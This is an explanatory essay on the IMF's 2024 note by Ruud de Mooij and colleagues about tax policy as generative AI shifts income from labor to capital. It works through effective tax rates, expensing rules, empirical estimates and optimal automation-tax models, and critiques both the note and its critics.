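# Ruud de Mooij on taxing capital and labor as AI automates work

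## Ruud de Mooij and the argument of the 2024 IMF note

Ruud de Mooij is a tax economist and a deputy director of the Fiscal Affairs Department at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble and advises its member countries on taxes and budgets. He came to the Fund from Erasmus University in Rotterdam, where he was a professor of public economics. He later headed the Fund's Tax Policy Division and, according to the IMF's profile *Ruud de Mooij*, has worked on tax policy with more than 25 countries. He was still a deputy director in March 2026, when the IMF's magazine published *The Art of Taxation*, which he wrote with Katherine Baer, another deputy director. Much of his writing is about taxing companies, including IMF blog posts on the tax advantage of debt over equity, Japan's corporate tax rate and the 2021 international agreement on taxing multinationals.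 KPMG's page *Ruud de Mooij* includes a piece under his name titled "How much can we shift taxes from labor to capital?", which is close to the question he and his colleagues took up for AI.

They did so in June 2024, in *Broadening the Gains from Generative AI*, by Brollo, Dabla-Norris and colleagues (2024). It is a Staff Discussion Note, which IMF staff publish to draw comments and encourage debate. Its views are those of its seven authors and not necessarily those of the IMF, its Executive Board or its management. The authors are listed alphabetically, but according to a footnote, Era Dabla-Norris and de Mooij led the work.

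### How the argument runs

The argument begins with how fast generative AI, which produces new text, images or code, could spread compared with steam power, electricity or early computers. Earlier waves of automation mostly removed routine low- and middle-skill jobs. De Mooij and his co-authors expect this one, which could spread much faster, to affect cognitive work as well. They add that AI could make robots more capable, which would put manual workers at risk too. If machines take over tasks faster than people find new ones, the labor share (the part of national income that goes to workers) may fall further than it already has.

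The word "may" matters because de Mooij and his co-authors list half a dozen unknowns, including how fast the technology will improve and whether it will replace workers or help them. They want governments to prepare both for business as usual and for severe disruption. The question was still open more than two years later, when Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, wrote in *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong* (2026) that there was so far no apparent impact on the job market, although IMF research on Asia and the Pacific had found that employers' demand fell by about 10 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI. The first step of the argument is therefore a forecast, and the rest depends on how far it comes true.

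If AI shifts income from wages to profits, dividends and capital gains, that money will go to far fewer people. In the European countries for which de Mooij and his co-authors had data, the top tenth of earners of labor income received 20 to 30 percent of all labor income, while the top tenth of earners of capital income received 60 to 95 percent of all capital income. A larger capital share would therefore probably widen inequality even if nothing else changed. De Mooij and his co-authors also expect AI to strengthen dominant firms in winner-take-all markets and so raise economic rents, which are profits above what investors need to put up the money.

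A shift from labor to capital income also reduces government revenue in advanced economies, because governments there take a smaller share of capital income than of labor income. In a hypothetical but realistic case, a government collects 35 percent of labor income and 25 percent of capital income. If 5 percent of national income moves from wages to profits, revenue falls by 0.5 percent of national income, even with no change in tax rates. Meanwhile, the government spends more on unemployment benefits and retraining.

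This step is a little weaker than it looks. The labor share falls by five points in the milder of the two AI scenarios, but output in that scenario also rises by about 17 percent. At the rates above, the government would collect more revenue in total, though a smaller share of output. Whether that is a problem depends on how much of the extra output it has to spend on people who lost their jobs.

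Governments also lose revenue when business owners report wages as profit to lower their taxes, a problem de Mooij studied with Gaëtan Nicodème in 2008. Someone who owns and works in a small business can often choose which way to report income, and more of it is reported as profit when profit is taxed less. De Mooij and his coauthors on the 2024 note think a falling labor share would amplify the loss, which is one reason they want governments to tax the two kinds of income at similar rates.

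The last step in the argument is that low taxes on capital, combined with high taxes on labor, make machines cheaper relative to workers and so may themselves add to displacement. The note's wording is cautious (low capital taxation "can contribute"), with good reason, since a great deal of capital, such as office buildings, makes workers more productive and does not replace them.

Most of this describes rich countries. In developing economies, where the personal income tax often reaches few people and the corporate tax matters more, governments generally tax capital income more heavily than labor income, so the case for higher capital taxes there has to rest on inequality and the need for revenue.

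### What the authors recommend

The tax advice in the 2024 note comes to this:

- Governments should not introduce a special tax on AI. De Mooij and co-authors think it would be hard to design and would hamper productivity growth, though their own simulations leave room for a temporary automation tax if the disruption is bad enough.
- Countries that give labor-displacing software or intangible assets more generous deductions than other assets should reconsider them. Countries that tax such assets much more heavily than others have the opposite problem, and may be holding up useful investment.
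- Advanced economies should reverse the long decline in taxes on capital income. The means are a stronger corporate income tax, with the new global minimum tax as a floor under it; a supplementary tax on excess profits in any industry; better enforcement against offshore evasion; and fuller taxation of capital gains.
- Across-the-board cuts in labor taxes might cost too much, but governments could consider tax credits for low-paid workers or for employers who create jobs.
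- A tax on carbon emissions should cover the electricity that AI servers use.

The other half of the note, on social protection, recommends broader and more generous unemployment insurance, retraining, and cash support for people who stay out of work for a long time. The evidence includes American local labor markets between 2000 and 2007, where industrial robots lowered wages about two-thirds less in states with generous unemployment benefits than in other states.

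The advice on deductions rests on neutrality, which Baer and De Mooij describe in their March 2026 article as a central principle of good tax design. Taxes should interfere as little as possible with decisions about work, saving, investment and consumption, so the tax system should neither favor nor penalize software. The 2024 note departs somewhat from this principle. It says that a heavier tax on labor-displacing assets works rather like an automation tax, and its objections to such a tax seem weaker the more disruptive AI is expected to be. Whether a finance minister should aim for equal treatment or a slight tilt toward workers again depends on the forecast.

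### The blog post and the interviews

On the day the note appeared, Dabla-Norris and de Mooij made the case to a wider public in a blunter IMF blog post, *Fiscal Policy Can Help Broaden the Gains of AI to Humanity* (2024). They write that a tax on AI "is not advisable" and that a chatbot could not pay one anyway, because only people pay taxes. Economists rightly make the same point about every business tax, since the burden ends up with owners, workers or customers. But it applies equally to the corporate income tax, which they want to strengthen, so it isn't a reason to reject an AI tax in particular. Their case against an AI tax therefore depends on their other reasons, that it would slow investment and be hard to put into practice.

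At the press briefing, Dabla-Norris said that countries could strengthen the taxes they already have before adding new ones. De Mooij was more tentative about the measures on capital income. "We think that these are options that countries can explore," he said, as Fitzgerald reported in *Countries need to take 'agile approach' in age of AI, IMF says*. The article wrongly lists a "global minimum wealth tax" among the note's suggestions. The note's suggestion was the global minimum tax on companies, under which large multinationals pay at least 15 percent on their profits in each country. On wealth taxes, which fall on what people own, the note has only a footnote referring readers to a separate IMF paper.

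De Mooij gave an interview to CNBC Africa the next day, *IMF on generative AI & fiscal policies* (2024). According to the broadcaster's machine-generated summary, which is a poor guide to his exact words, he noted that some countries tax investment in AI lightly and others heavily, and suggested that they reconsider this as the risk to jobs grows. He called for stronger taxes on corporate income and capital gains. He also argued against too wide a gap between the tax rates on capital and labor, because people respond by relabeling their income.

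The Fund's leadership has since moved in the same direction, which gives these ideas more standing than a discussion note alone would. In October 2026 Georgieva recommended that governments set taxes so that they neither excessively favor nor impede automation, and warned that AI could reduce labor income and erode the tax base. The Irish Times took the headline of *'A slow-moving tsunami'* (2026) from a phrase she used in Bangkok that week. In November Mann reported in *IMF Wants Tax Systems Ready for AI Age* (2026) that the IMF was still not proposing an AI tax.

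### What a tax does to one machine

Judging the argument requires two ways of measuring a tax, and one example can explain both. A company uses its shareholders' money to buy a machine for 100. The machine brings in some money exactly one year later and is then worthless. Investors could earn 5 percent elsewhere, so the machine must earn at least 5 percent, the normal return, for them to break even. Profit is taxed at 25 percent, and the company can use any deduction against its other profits.

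Without a tax, the machine is just worth buying if it brings in 105. The tax is on profit, so companies may deduct what the machine cost, but usually not all at once. Tax law spreads the cost over the asset's life in yearly deductions, called depreciation allowances. This machine lasts a year, so there is one deduction of 100, a year after the purchase. If the machine brings in 105, taxable profit is 5, the tax is 1.25, and the investors have 103.75 left. They need 105 after tax, so the machine must bring in 106.67. The tax has raised the required pretax return from 5 to 6.67 percent.

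The marginal effective tax rate is that rise divided by the required pretax return, which here is 1.67 / 6.67, or 25 percent. It applies to an investment that only just breaks even, the kind a company might drop because of the tax.

Suppose instead that the company may deduct the full 100 on the day it buys the machine, which is called expensing. It saves 25 in tax immediately, so its shareholders put in only 75. A year later it pays a quarter of whatever the machine brings in. If that is 105, the tax is 26.25, leaving 78.75, a 5 percent return on the shareholders' 75. The required return is back at 5 percent, so the marginal effective tax rate is zero. In effect, the state has bought a quarter of the machine and collects a quarter of the proceeds.

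The difference comes only from when the cost is deducted. For a tax rate *t* and deductions with a present value of *A* per unit of cost, the machine must bring in 1.05 × (1 − *tA*) / (1 − *t*) for each unit spent. The tax rate cancels out if the full cost is deducted immediately (*A* = 1), but not if it is deducted a year later (*A* = 1/1.05).

The state can still collect revenue when the marginal rate is zero. Suppose the machine is highly profitable and brings in 120, worth 114.29 today, so the excess profit, or rent, is 14.29. Under expensing, the state gives up 25 now and receives 30 in a year, worth 28.57 today. It gains 3.57, a quarter of the rent.

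| Machine brings in | Deduction | Tax today | Tax in a year | Present value of tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | a year later | 0 | 1.25 | 1.19 |
| 105 | at once | −25 | 26.25 | 0 |
| 120 | a year later | 0 | 5 | 4.76 |
| 120 | at once | −25 | 30 | 3.57 |

The other measure, the average tax rate, is cruder. It is the tax paid on an income divided by that income. In both of the bottom rows, the company pays a total of 5 in tax on a profit of 20 over the machine's life, so the average rate is 25 percent. The marginal rate, however, is 25 percent in one case and zero in the other. The average rate therefore measures how much the state takes but is a poor guide to whether the tax discourages investment.

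The IMF now leans toward letting companies deduct investment early. Lawder (2026), in *IMF research shows better tax system design can raise revenue*, reports the IMF's October 2026 finding that typical corporate taxes raise the cost of capital by 15 to 20 percent on average, partly because companies do not fully recover what they invest. The IMF also found that letting companies deduct investment immediately, while continuing to tax rents, could raise the long-run capital stock by 6.4 percent in advanced economies. This fits a bit awkwardly with the 2024 note, which lists full expensing of software and computer hardware in the United States among the reforms that may have encouraged automation. Expensing every asset would remove software's advantage over buildings, but it would also make capital in general cheaper relative to workers.

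### Two claims that are easy to merge

That awkwardness comes from two separate claims in the note, both of which people shorten to "the tax system favors machines". The first is that governments tax capital as a whole more lightly than labor. The note supports this with average tax rates, which it calculates from the taxes people and companies actually paid. The second is that governments tax labor-saving assets, such as software, more lightly than other assets, such as buildings. The note supports this with marginal effective tax rates, which it takes from calculations based on the tax rules.

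Either claim can be true without the other. A government might collect the same share of capital income as of labor income and still let companies deduct the cost of software immediately but the cost of offices over decades. Or it might tax all capital equally lightly, including software. The remedies also differ. Changing the depreciation rules for software addresses the second problem but may do very little about the first, while a higher tax on capital gains does the reverse.

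De Mooij and his co-authors find that average taxes are lower on capital than on labor across advanced economies as a group. The United States, Germany and some other countries also tax software and computer hardware more lightly than buildings, but most countries tax them more heavily.

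## Measured tax rates: where tax systems favor capital over labor

To find out which assets a tax system favors, de Mooij and his co-authors subtracted each country's marginal effective tax rate on buildings from its rates on software, computer hardware and intellectual property. A negative number means the asset has a tax advantage over buildings. Buildings are a sensible baseline because, unlike some software and patents, they don't generally replace workers.

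The figures on software and hardware come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and cover up to 85 economies between 2017 and 2022. The figures on intellectual property (patents, trademarks and similar rights that a company buys) come from ZEW, a German economic research institute. They cover only 34 countries, and their country ranking includes only the 27 EU members.

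### Software, hardware and patents

Almost every country in the data taxes intellectual property more lightly than buildings, probably because governments hope that one company's inventions will help others. But most economies tax software and hardware more heavily than buildings. The exceptions, which tend to tax them more lightly, include Germany, the United States, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Singapore and Hong Kong.

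In most countries, the corporate tax does not push companies to replace workers with software, contrary to a common complaint about tax law. De Mooij and his co-authors accept this and add that the heavier tax is especially common in developing economies.

A government can tax software heavily without meaning to. If the law spreads deductions for a program's cost over five years but the program is obsolete after three, the company is still waiting for deductions on something it no longer uses, which raises the marginal tax rate on the investment. The marginal rate falls for an office building that stays in use after its cost has been fully deducted.

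Several countries have moved toward more generous treatment. The United States let companies deduct bought software and hardware in full from 2018, and Germany did something similar in 2021. Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic sped up deductions for bought intellectual property in the early 2000s. De Mooij and his co-authors also list India, saying its 2020 cut in the corporate tax rate made depreciation allowances for software and hardware more valuable. That can't be quite right, because a deduction saves less tax at a lower rate. The cut may still have narrowed the gap with buildings, because a lower rate most helps investments whose deductions come too slowly.

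The overall change between 2017 and 2022 was small. Even among countries that changed their tax treatment, the median improvement relative to buildings was about 0.8 percentage points for software and about 3 points for hardware.

A bigger difficulty is that the tax data have no asset class for things that replace workers. For software, de Mooij and his co-authors cite an elasticity of substitution of 1.7, so if software becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to labor, companies use 1.7 percent more software per worker. When the elasticity is above one, labor's share of combined spending on the two falls as software gets cheaper. But 1.7 is an average over payroll systems, design tools and all the other software that companies buy. For hardware, they rely on studies from the 1990s, which found that computers replaced low-skilled workers and helped high-skilled ones. It is unclear whether that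 holds for chips that run AI models. A company that adopts generative AI may also spend a good deal on researchers and staff training, which are labor costs and don't appear in the comparison.

### Borrowed money

All of these rates assume that companies invest their shareholders' money rather than borrowed money. That is a strong assumption, because companies can usually deduct the interest they pay to lenders but not the return they owe to shareholders. De Mooij has written about this tax advantage of debt for the IMF.

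Suppose the machine from the previous section costs 100 and lasts a year, investors require a 5 percent return, and the tax rate is 25 percent. If the company borrows the 100, a year later it deducts both the cost of the machine and 5 in interest. A machine that brings in 105 then leaves no taxable profit, so the tax does not raise the required return.

If the company borrows and also deducts the machine's cost immediately, it gets 25 back in tax on the day of purchase and borrows only 75. A year later it owes 78.75, including 3.75 in interest. If the machine brings in 103.75, the company deducts the interest, pays a quarter of the remaining 100 in tax, and has 78.75 left to repay the lender. It therefore breaks even on a machine that earns 3.75 percent, less than the lender charges.

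| Source of money | Deduction of cost | Required pretax return | Marginal effective tax rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | a year later | 6.67% | 25% |
| Shareholders | at once | 5% | 0 |
| Lender | a year later | 5% | 0 |
| Lender | at once | 3.75% | −33% |

In the last row, the tax becomes a subsidy unless the country limits interest deductions or taxes the lender enough to offset the subsidy.

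Equity-only tax rates probably overstate how much tax favors software over buildings. Banks lend more readily against an office than against a software license, so companies are likely to use more debt for offices, which lowers the true tax on them. For new servers in a data center, equity-only rates understate the tax advantage if the country allows immediate deduction. The tax rate on the servers is then about zero with equity and below zero with borrowed money.

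### The American rules since July 2025

De Mooij and his co-authors expected full expensing in the United States to expire by 2026, but Congress made it permanent for equipment in July 2025. In *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, Adam Michel of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, writes that companies can now immediately deduct the cost of equipment, research and development, and manufacturing structures, but must spread the cost of other structures over three to four decades.

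A data center's servers and chips are equipment, so the owner can deduct their cost at once. The building is not a factory, so it presumably counts among the other structures. At a normal return of 5 percent, deductions spread evenly over 40 years are worth about 43 cents today for each dollar of cost. By the formula from the previous section, at the federal corporate rate of 21 percent, the building must therefore bring in about 15 percent more, in present value, than it would need to without the tax, while the servers need to bring in nothing extra.

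Tax rules also favor software. The expensing rules that began in 2018 already covered purchased software, and software that a company writes itself generally counts as research and development. An AI developer can therefore deduct most of what it spends on building models in the United States about as quickly as ordinary running costs such as electricity.

This is roughly the opposite of what de Mooij and his co-authors suggested for countries that favor labor-displacing assets. It makes the tax system more neutral in one respect, since a manufacturer now gets the same tax treatment for a factory as for the robots inside it. But offices where people do work that generative AI might take over still follow the slow depreciation schedule.

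### The gap in average rates

According to de Mooij and his co-authors, advanced economies taxed capital and labor at similar average rates in the early 1980s, but by 2018 the average rate on capital as a whole was almost 10 percentage points lower. The rate on capital fell significantly in Canada, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. In France and Italy it held fairly steady, and the gap grew mainly because the rate on labor rose. Developing economies tax both less than advanced economies do, and generally tax capital more than labor.

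The underlying data come from four economists who combined tax receipts with national accounts for 154 countries, in many cases back to 1965, but their own results look rather different. In the latest version of *Capital Taxation, Development, and Globalization*, Bachas, Fisher-Post and colleagues (2024) find that the average tax rate on capital in high-income countries fell from 38–39 percent in the late 1960s to 32–33 percent in the late 2010s. Worldwide, the rate on labor rose from 16 to 25 percent while the rate on capital fell from 32 to 26 percent, still very slightly above the rate on labor.

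The main difference in method is that Bachas and colleagues count property and wealth taxes as taxes on capital, and de Mooij and his co-authors do not. Leaving them out can make a large difference. In an earlier version of their work, *Globalization and Factor Income Taxation* (2022), Bachas, Fisher-Post and colleagues put the capital share in rich countries at 28 percent of net output. At that share, counting property and wealth taxes worth 2.8 percent of output would be enough to close a 10-point gap.

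De Mooij and his co-authors left out property taxes to focus on the taxes that affect a firm's decision to automate. This is reasonable, because a tax on someone's house doesn't affect whether a bank replaces its clerks. But they seem to have left the income from housing in the data. Capital income there includes rents, and even the rent that homeowners notionally pay themselves, which governments mostly do not tax as income. If property taxes are removed from the numerator but housing income stays in the denominator, the average tax rate on capital looks lower than the actual rate on business profits.

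Neither team includes consumption taxes, but this omission matters less. Bachas, Fisher-Post and colleagues (2022) explain in *Globalisation and the effective taxation of capital versus labour* that they would divide these taxes between capital and labor in proportion to income, which would raise both rates without changing the gap between them.

The personal income tax is harder to divide between labor and capital, because governments rarely publish how much of it falls on wages and how much on dividends, rents and capital gains. Bachas and colleagues start from US data, which suggest that about 15 percent of the revenue comes from capital. They then adjust this share for each country and year, which gives a range of 7 to 32 percent. When they instead tried fixed shares of zero and 30 percent, the results barely changed for developing countries but varied widely for high-income countries.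 The 10-point gap should have a similar margin of error, since de Mooij and his co-authors also had to divide up the personal income tax.

None of this disproves the gap. Corporations in high-income countries paid an average of 19 percent of their profits in corporate tax by the late 2010s, down from 27 percent in the 1960s, and corporations will presumably earn most of the profits from AI. That 19 percent, plus whatever tax shareholders pay later, is more useful than an average capital tax rate that includes housing to a finance minister estimating how much revenue will be lost if wages turn into profits.

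### Why the average says little about automation

Even a reliably measured gap of 10 points wouldn't show that taxes encourage companies to automate. A company choosing between a clerk and a program compares their future costs. The average tax rate on capital combines the tax on that program with taxes on monopoly profits, decades-old investments and retired shareholders' dividends. As the machine example showed, the average rate can be 25 percent while the marginal rate is zero.

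The rate on labor has a similar problem. Companies deduct wages in full, so the corporate tax doesn't affect the decision to hire. Income and payroll taxes make a clerk more expensive to employ only to the extent that clerks can get higher pay to compensate. If workers take home less instead, the tax gives the employer no reason to prefer the program to the clerk.

In developing countries, the average tax rate on capital rose from 10 to 18 percent between 1989 and 2018, according to Bachas and colleagues. It reached 24 percent in China and 27 percent in Brazil. Yet other researchers have found that the burden written into tax law fell in developing countries as well as in rich ones. The average rate rose because the economy shifted toward corporations, which grew from 53 to 62 percent of output, and away from the self-employed and small unincorporated businesses, which are much harder to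 tax. Bachas and colleagues attribute about a third of the rise to trade, which favored larger firms. A Brazilian company could therefore have faced a lower tax on its next machine while the country's average rate on capital almost quadrupled.

### Corporate tax cuts and the labor share

De Mooij and his co-authors also tested more directly whether taxes affect workers' share of income. Their regression compares each of 42 advanced and emerging economies with itself over time, controlling for worldwide changes from year to year, wages, the price of capital, trade and financial development. The table shows how many percentage points the labor share changes when a tax rate is one point higher, with standard errors in brackets.

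| Countries | Corporate tax rate | Top personal tax rate | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.02 (0.02) | −0.04 (0.02) | 1,086 |
| Advanced | 0.10 (0.06) | −0.11 (0.04) | 399 |
| Emerging and developing | −0.01 (0.03) | −0.06 (0.03) | 687 |

The regression shows a positive and significant effect of the corporate rate only among advanced economies. Even there, the effect is significant only at the 10 percent level, the weakest of the usual thresholds, and not at the 5 percent level that most economists would want to see. The effect is indistinguishable from zero in the full sample of 42 economies and among emerging economies. In the box that presents the result, they incorrectly write that the effect is positive and significant for the full sample.

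From this they estimate that tax changes between 2005 and 2018 lowered the labor share in advanced economies by 0.58 points. The average corporate rate fell by 3.8 points, which accounts for 0.38 points of the decline (3.8 × 0.10), and the average top personal rate rose by 1.8 points, which accounts for the other 0.20 (1.8 × 0.11). About a third of the estimated effect therefore comes from higher personal taxes rather than lower taxes on capital. The 95 percent confidence interval for the corporate part runs from just below zero to about 0.8 points.

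The 0.58 figure applies to 32 advanced economies, but the regression can't have included that many. With one observation per country per year from 1990 to 2018, the 687 observations for emerging economies require at least 24 countries, which leaves at most 18 advanced economies in the sample of 42. (The text gives the period as 1990–2008, but 42 countries over 19 years could supply only 798 observations.) The estimate for 32 countries therefore seems to rely on data from about half of them.

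Even at face value, the effect is small. A corporate tax rate 10 points higher would be associated with a labor share about one point higher, whereas the labor share falls by five points in the milder of the two AI scenarios in the 2024 note. Some of that one point may also reflect owners relabeling wages as profits. The personal tax result, which is the more precisely estimated of the two, fits that explanation rather well, since a higher tax on wages gives owners more reason to relabel them.

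The regression also uses headline tax rates, so it can't show how an investment incentive such as expensing affects jobs. De Mooij and his co-authors cite American research on both sides of that question. They cite Kaymak and Schott's 2023 paper on corporate tax cuts in manufacturing for the case in which tax cuts pay for machines that replace workers, and Garrett, Ohrn and Suárez Serrato's 2020 study of local labor markets for the case in which new equipment makes workers more productive. They conclude that the net effect is an empirical question, which their own regression does little to answer.

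### Michel's case that capital is not undertaxed

Michel thinks the whole story is wrong, starting with the labor share. In American data, after taxes and depreciation, he finds it close to its long-run average of 69 percent. It rose until the early 2000s, then dipped and recovered. De Mooij and his co-authors write that the labor share has fallen steadily since the 1980s in most advanced economies. The figures from Bachas and colleagues, who also subtract depreciation, fall between these two accounts. They find that labor's share in rich countries fell slowly, by about three points between 1965 and 2018.

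Michel also argues that investment mostly helps workers, and cites a review in which 1 percent more capital per worker raises wages by about 3 percent. That number is hard to believe, because in the standard textbook model the effect equals capital's share of income. Michel's own figures put that share at 31 percent, so wages should rise by about 0.3 percent, and the 3 percent may be a decimal error. Michel's claim that research "consistently" finds that new technology helps workers is also too strong. A well-known exception is the evidence that industrial robots in the United States lowered both employment and wages in the places that used them most.

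Michel's argument is stronger when applied to the company's decision. Companies deduct wages in the year they pay them, and Michel says that letting them deduct machines just as fast is equal treatment, not a subsidy. This holds for a machine bought with shareholders' money, which faces a marginal tax rate of zero, the same as the corporate tax on hiring. If the company borrows, the tax system favors the machine over the worker. The interest deduction is worth more the longer the company waits for its return, and a clerk usually starts to earn back a salary within weeks, so the deduction is worth less for wages.

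That leaves the payroll tax that employers pay. Michel answers that economists generally expect workers to bear it through lower pay. That is the usual view, but it applies to the long run. Until pay adjusts, and wherever a minimum wage stops it from falling, the tax makes workers more expensive to employ.

Michel's comparison of total tax burdens is less convincing. For labor, he gives a top federal rate of 40.8 percent and an average of 17 percent. For capital, a company pays 21 percent on its profit and a top-rate shareholder pays up to 23.8 percent on what remains, for a combined 39.8 percent. The two top rates nearly match. Effective rates on investment, which Michel takes from the economist Kyle Pomerleau, generally fall between the mid-20s and the mid-30s. The average U.S. rate on capital that Bachas and colleagues calculate, 25 percent in 2018, is at the bottom of that range, and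 it includes state and local taxes. In the 1960s it was above 40 percent.

The 39.8 percent figure also assumes that the shareholder eventually pays tax. Someone who holds shares in a successful AI company owes no tax on the gain until they sell. If they die without selling, their heirs' taxable gain is measured from the shares' market value at that time, so no one ever pays income tax on the earlier gain. Leaving estate tax aside, the profit behind those shares is then taxed at no more than the 21 percent corporate rate, while a highly paid engineer at the same company pays 40.8 percent on the last dollar of salary.

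## Economic models: taxing AI, taxing capital and the cost of displaced workers

Economists use models of how taxes change output, jobs and wages to work out what tax rates should be, because even a perfect measure of the gap between two rates doesn't show what either should be. The usual starting point is a 1971 paper by Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees, who showed that a government should not interfere with companies' choice of production methods, even if every tax it can use distorts people's behavior in some way. If a tax makes a bank keep clerks on work that a program could do with fewer resources, the economy produces less, so there is less to share. It is better to let the bank pick the cheapest method and then tax what people earn or spend.

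Economists usually take this principle, called production efficiency, to mean that all capital should face the same marginal effective tax rate, which rules out a special tax on robots or AI. But the proof assumes well-functioning markets and a government that can freely set taxes on wages, capital and goods. De Mooij and his co-authors start from this result, then assess several models in which one of those assumptions fails.

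Beraja and Zorzi study workers who lose their jobs and can't borrow while they retrain. A company that automates spends money now to cut costs later, and weighs the two at the market interest rate. A displaced worker with no savings needs money now, so higher wages in ten years are worth little to them. Companies therefore automate too fast, and a tax that slows them down can make the economy more efficient, though only during the transition.

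Other models justify a tax by its effect on wages. If robots replace low-skilled workers, a robot tax raises those workers' pay relative to everyone else's, which justifies the tax when the government has no better way to redistribute income. Costinot and Werning put the best rate at between 1 and 3.7 percent of a robot's price, which would hardly change most companies' plans. Thuemmel finds that the best policy can be a subsidy, because robots mostly replace people in routine jobs in the middle of the pay scale. A robot tax then narrows the gap between the middle and the top but widens the gap between the middle and the bottom. De Mooij and his co-authors think the effects of a tax on generative AI would vary even more across skill levels.

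### The American tax code and excessive automation

The most detailed case for an automation tax is based on slow labor markets. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, put the effective US tax on labor at 25.5 percent. Most of that is the 15.3 percent payroll tax and an average income tax of about 10 percent. It is 33.5 percent including the public benefits people lose when they take a job. The effective tax on software and equipment was about 20 percent in 2000, 10 percent in the 2010s and 5 percent after the 2017 tax reform. Unlike the equity-only rates in the previous section, these rates cover borrowed money, unincorporated businesses and the taxes investors pay.

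In their model, the economy consists of many tasks, ordered by how much better people are at them than machines. Companies use machines for the tasks where people have the least advantage and workers for the rest. The dividing line falls where machines and workers cost the same. When capital gets cheaper, the line moves, and machines take over tasks they are barely better at.

Suppose a clerk costs an employer 100 and a program that does the same work costs 99. The company saves 1 by switching. After a 25.5 percent tax, the clerk took home 74.50. Acemoglu and his co-authors also assume that a worker's next best option is worth 15 percent less than the job's take-home pay, based on how much people's earnings fall after they lose a job. The clerk's time is therefore worth about 63 in its next best use. Because the tax on capital is so low, the program costs society almost 99, and it replaces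 labor that cost society about 63.

To find the best tax rates, they use a pair of formulas in which *ε* measures how strongly the supply of capital or labor responds to tax, and *m* reflects how badly the government needs revenue:

- Capital: *τ* / (1 − *τ*) = *m* / *ε*
- Labor: *τ* / (1 − *τ*) = *m* / *ε* − 0.15 × (1 − *m*)

They set *ε* at 0.65 for capital and 0.7 for labor, so the two respond about equally. With *m* at about 0.24, the best tax rates are 26.65 percent on capital and 18.22 percent on labor. The 15 percent term accounts for nearly all of the difference.

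The table compares the tax system of the 2010s with alternatives. It gives changes in welfare as equivalent percentage changes in consumption.

| Policy | Capital tax | Labor tax | Automation tax | Employment | Labor share | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010s system | 10% | 25.5% | 0 | – | 56% | – |
| Best general taxes | 26.65% | 18.22% | 0 | +4.02% | +0.78 points | +0.38% |
| Automation tax alone | 10% | 25.5% | 10.15% | +1.14% | +1.93 points | +0.09% |
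| Automation tax, lower capital tax | 8.39% | 25.5% | 12.9% | +1.59% | +2.44 points | +0.14% |
| Automation tax, lower labor tax | 10% | 24.89% | 13.07% | +1.96% | +2.54 points | +0.18% |

An automation tax of 10.15 percent means that companies automate a task only if doing so cuts its cost by more than 10.15 percent. If the taxes on capital and labor are set correctly, no automation tax is needed, because the prices companies pay for workers and software then reflect what each costs society, and the cheaper option for a company is also the cheaper one for society. The automation tax is a second-best option for governments that can't set those taxes correctly, perhaps because they can't afford to cut taxes on labor or because owners of capital would resist a higher tax or move their money abroad.

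Acemoglu and colleagues allow for exceptions. If workers' bargaining power differs between tasks, companies may automate too much even under the best general taxes. If inventors have already focused too much on automation, the government may need to steer research toward technology that creates new tasks for people.

The 2024 note cites the main result in a footnote, but its advice doesn't quite match that result. De Mooij and his co-authors want higher taxes on capital but warn that broad cuts in labor taxes might cost too much. In the model, when labor taxes can't fall, the best policy is an automation tax combined with a slightly lower tax on capital, so that companies use more machines for the tasks that machines do best. The note's case for higher capital taxes therefore has to rest on inequality and the need for more revenue. The model includes neither, since it has a single typical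 household and a fixed level of public spending.

The 10 percent tax on capital is the easiest number to dispute. The Congressional Budget Office estimated higher rates in 2014, mainly because it left out temporary investment deductions and used the statutory corporate rate. Since Congress has now made full expensing permanent for equipment, leaving it out looks like the worse choice. But Michel's estimates, between the mid-20s and the mid-30s, are also far higher than 10 percent. The formulas above pair a labor tax of 25.5 percent with a capital tax of about 32 percent, so at Michel's rates most of the bias against labor disappears. The labor rate may also be too high, because it counts the whole payroll tax as a loss to workers, although part of that tax earns them a pension.

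The response of saving is just as uncertain. The tax rates of the 2010s would be right only if *ε* for capital were about 2.8. The estimates that Acemoglu and his co-authors cite run from 0.2 to 0.65 over four to eight years, and up to 1.9 in the long run for the very wealthy. These estimates could be a fair amount too low and the tax rates would still not be right, although many theoretical models assume that the response is infinite.

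### The note's own simulation

De Mooij and his co-authors built a different model, with two equally large sectors and three kinds of people: owners of firms, workers and the unemployed. Automated capital in one sector becomes four times as productive by 2030, and employment in that sector falls by 20 percent over about 15 years. Unemployment rises during the transition because people need time and retraining to change sectors, and the unemployed have only their benefits to live on. Eventually, wages across the economy rise by about 15 percent and unemployment falls below its starting level, because the other sector needs more workers.

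The government pays for extra unemployment benefits with either a temporary tax on labor or a temporary tax on automated capital. Compared with the labor tax, the automation tax slows the replacement of workers, which lowers unemployment over the first 15 years. It also lowers average wages, because companies are less productive. Overall welfare falls if workers can change sectors fairly easily. If changing sectors is very hard, welfare rises, even if the government doesn't care about redistribution.

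This result is useful, but the simulation compares an automation tax only with a tax on labor, not with the stronger general taxes on profits and capital gains that the note recommends. An automation tax might perform worse than an excess profits tax even when moving between jobs is very costly. The model probably also exaggerates the hardship of unemployment for well-paid office workers, who may have savings, as the note acknowledges.

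The size of the shock is also a guess, based on a McKinsey projection that automation could replace 20 to 30 percent of the time people spend on work activities by 2030. McKinsey's figure includes people who keep their jobs but work fewer hours, whereas in the model all the lost hours come from lost jobs.

### Why the note still rejects an AI tax

A tax that looks good in a model can be hard to define in law. Tax codes sort assets by characteristics such as how long they last, and an accountant can't tell from an invoice whether a language model will replace a translator or help one. The automation tax in the model by Acemoglu and his co-authors is even harder to define, because it applies only to tasks that people still do nearly as well as machines. If two similar assets face different rates, companies will relabel one as the other. They can also avoid the tax by running their AI in another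 country. De Mooij and his co-authors also cite Prettner and Strulik, who find that robot taxes slow growth too much to be a good way of redistributing income.

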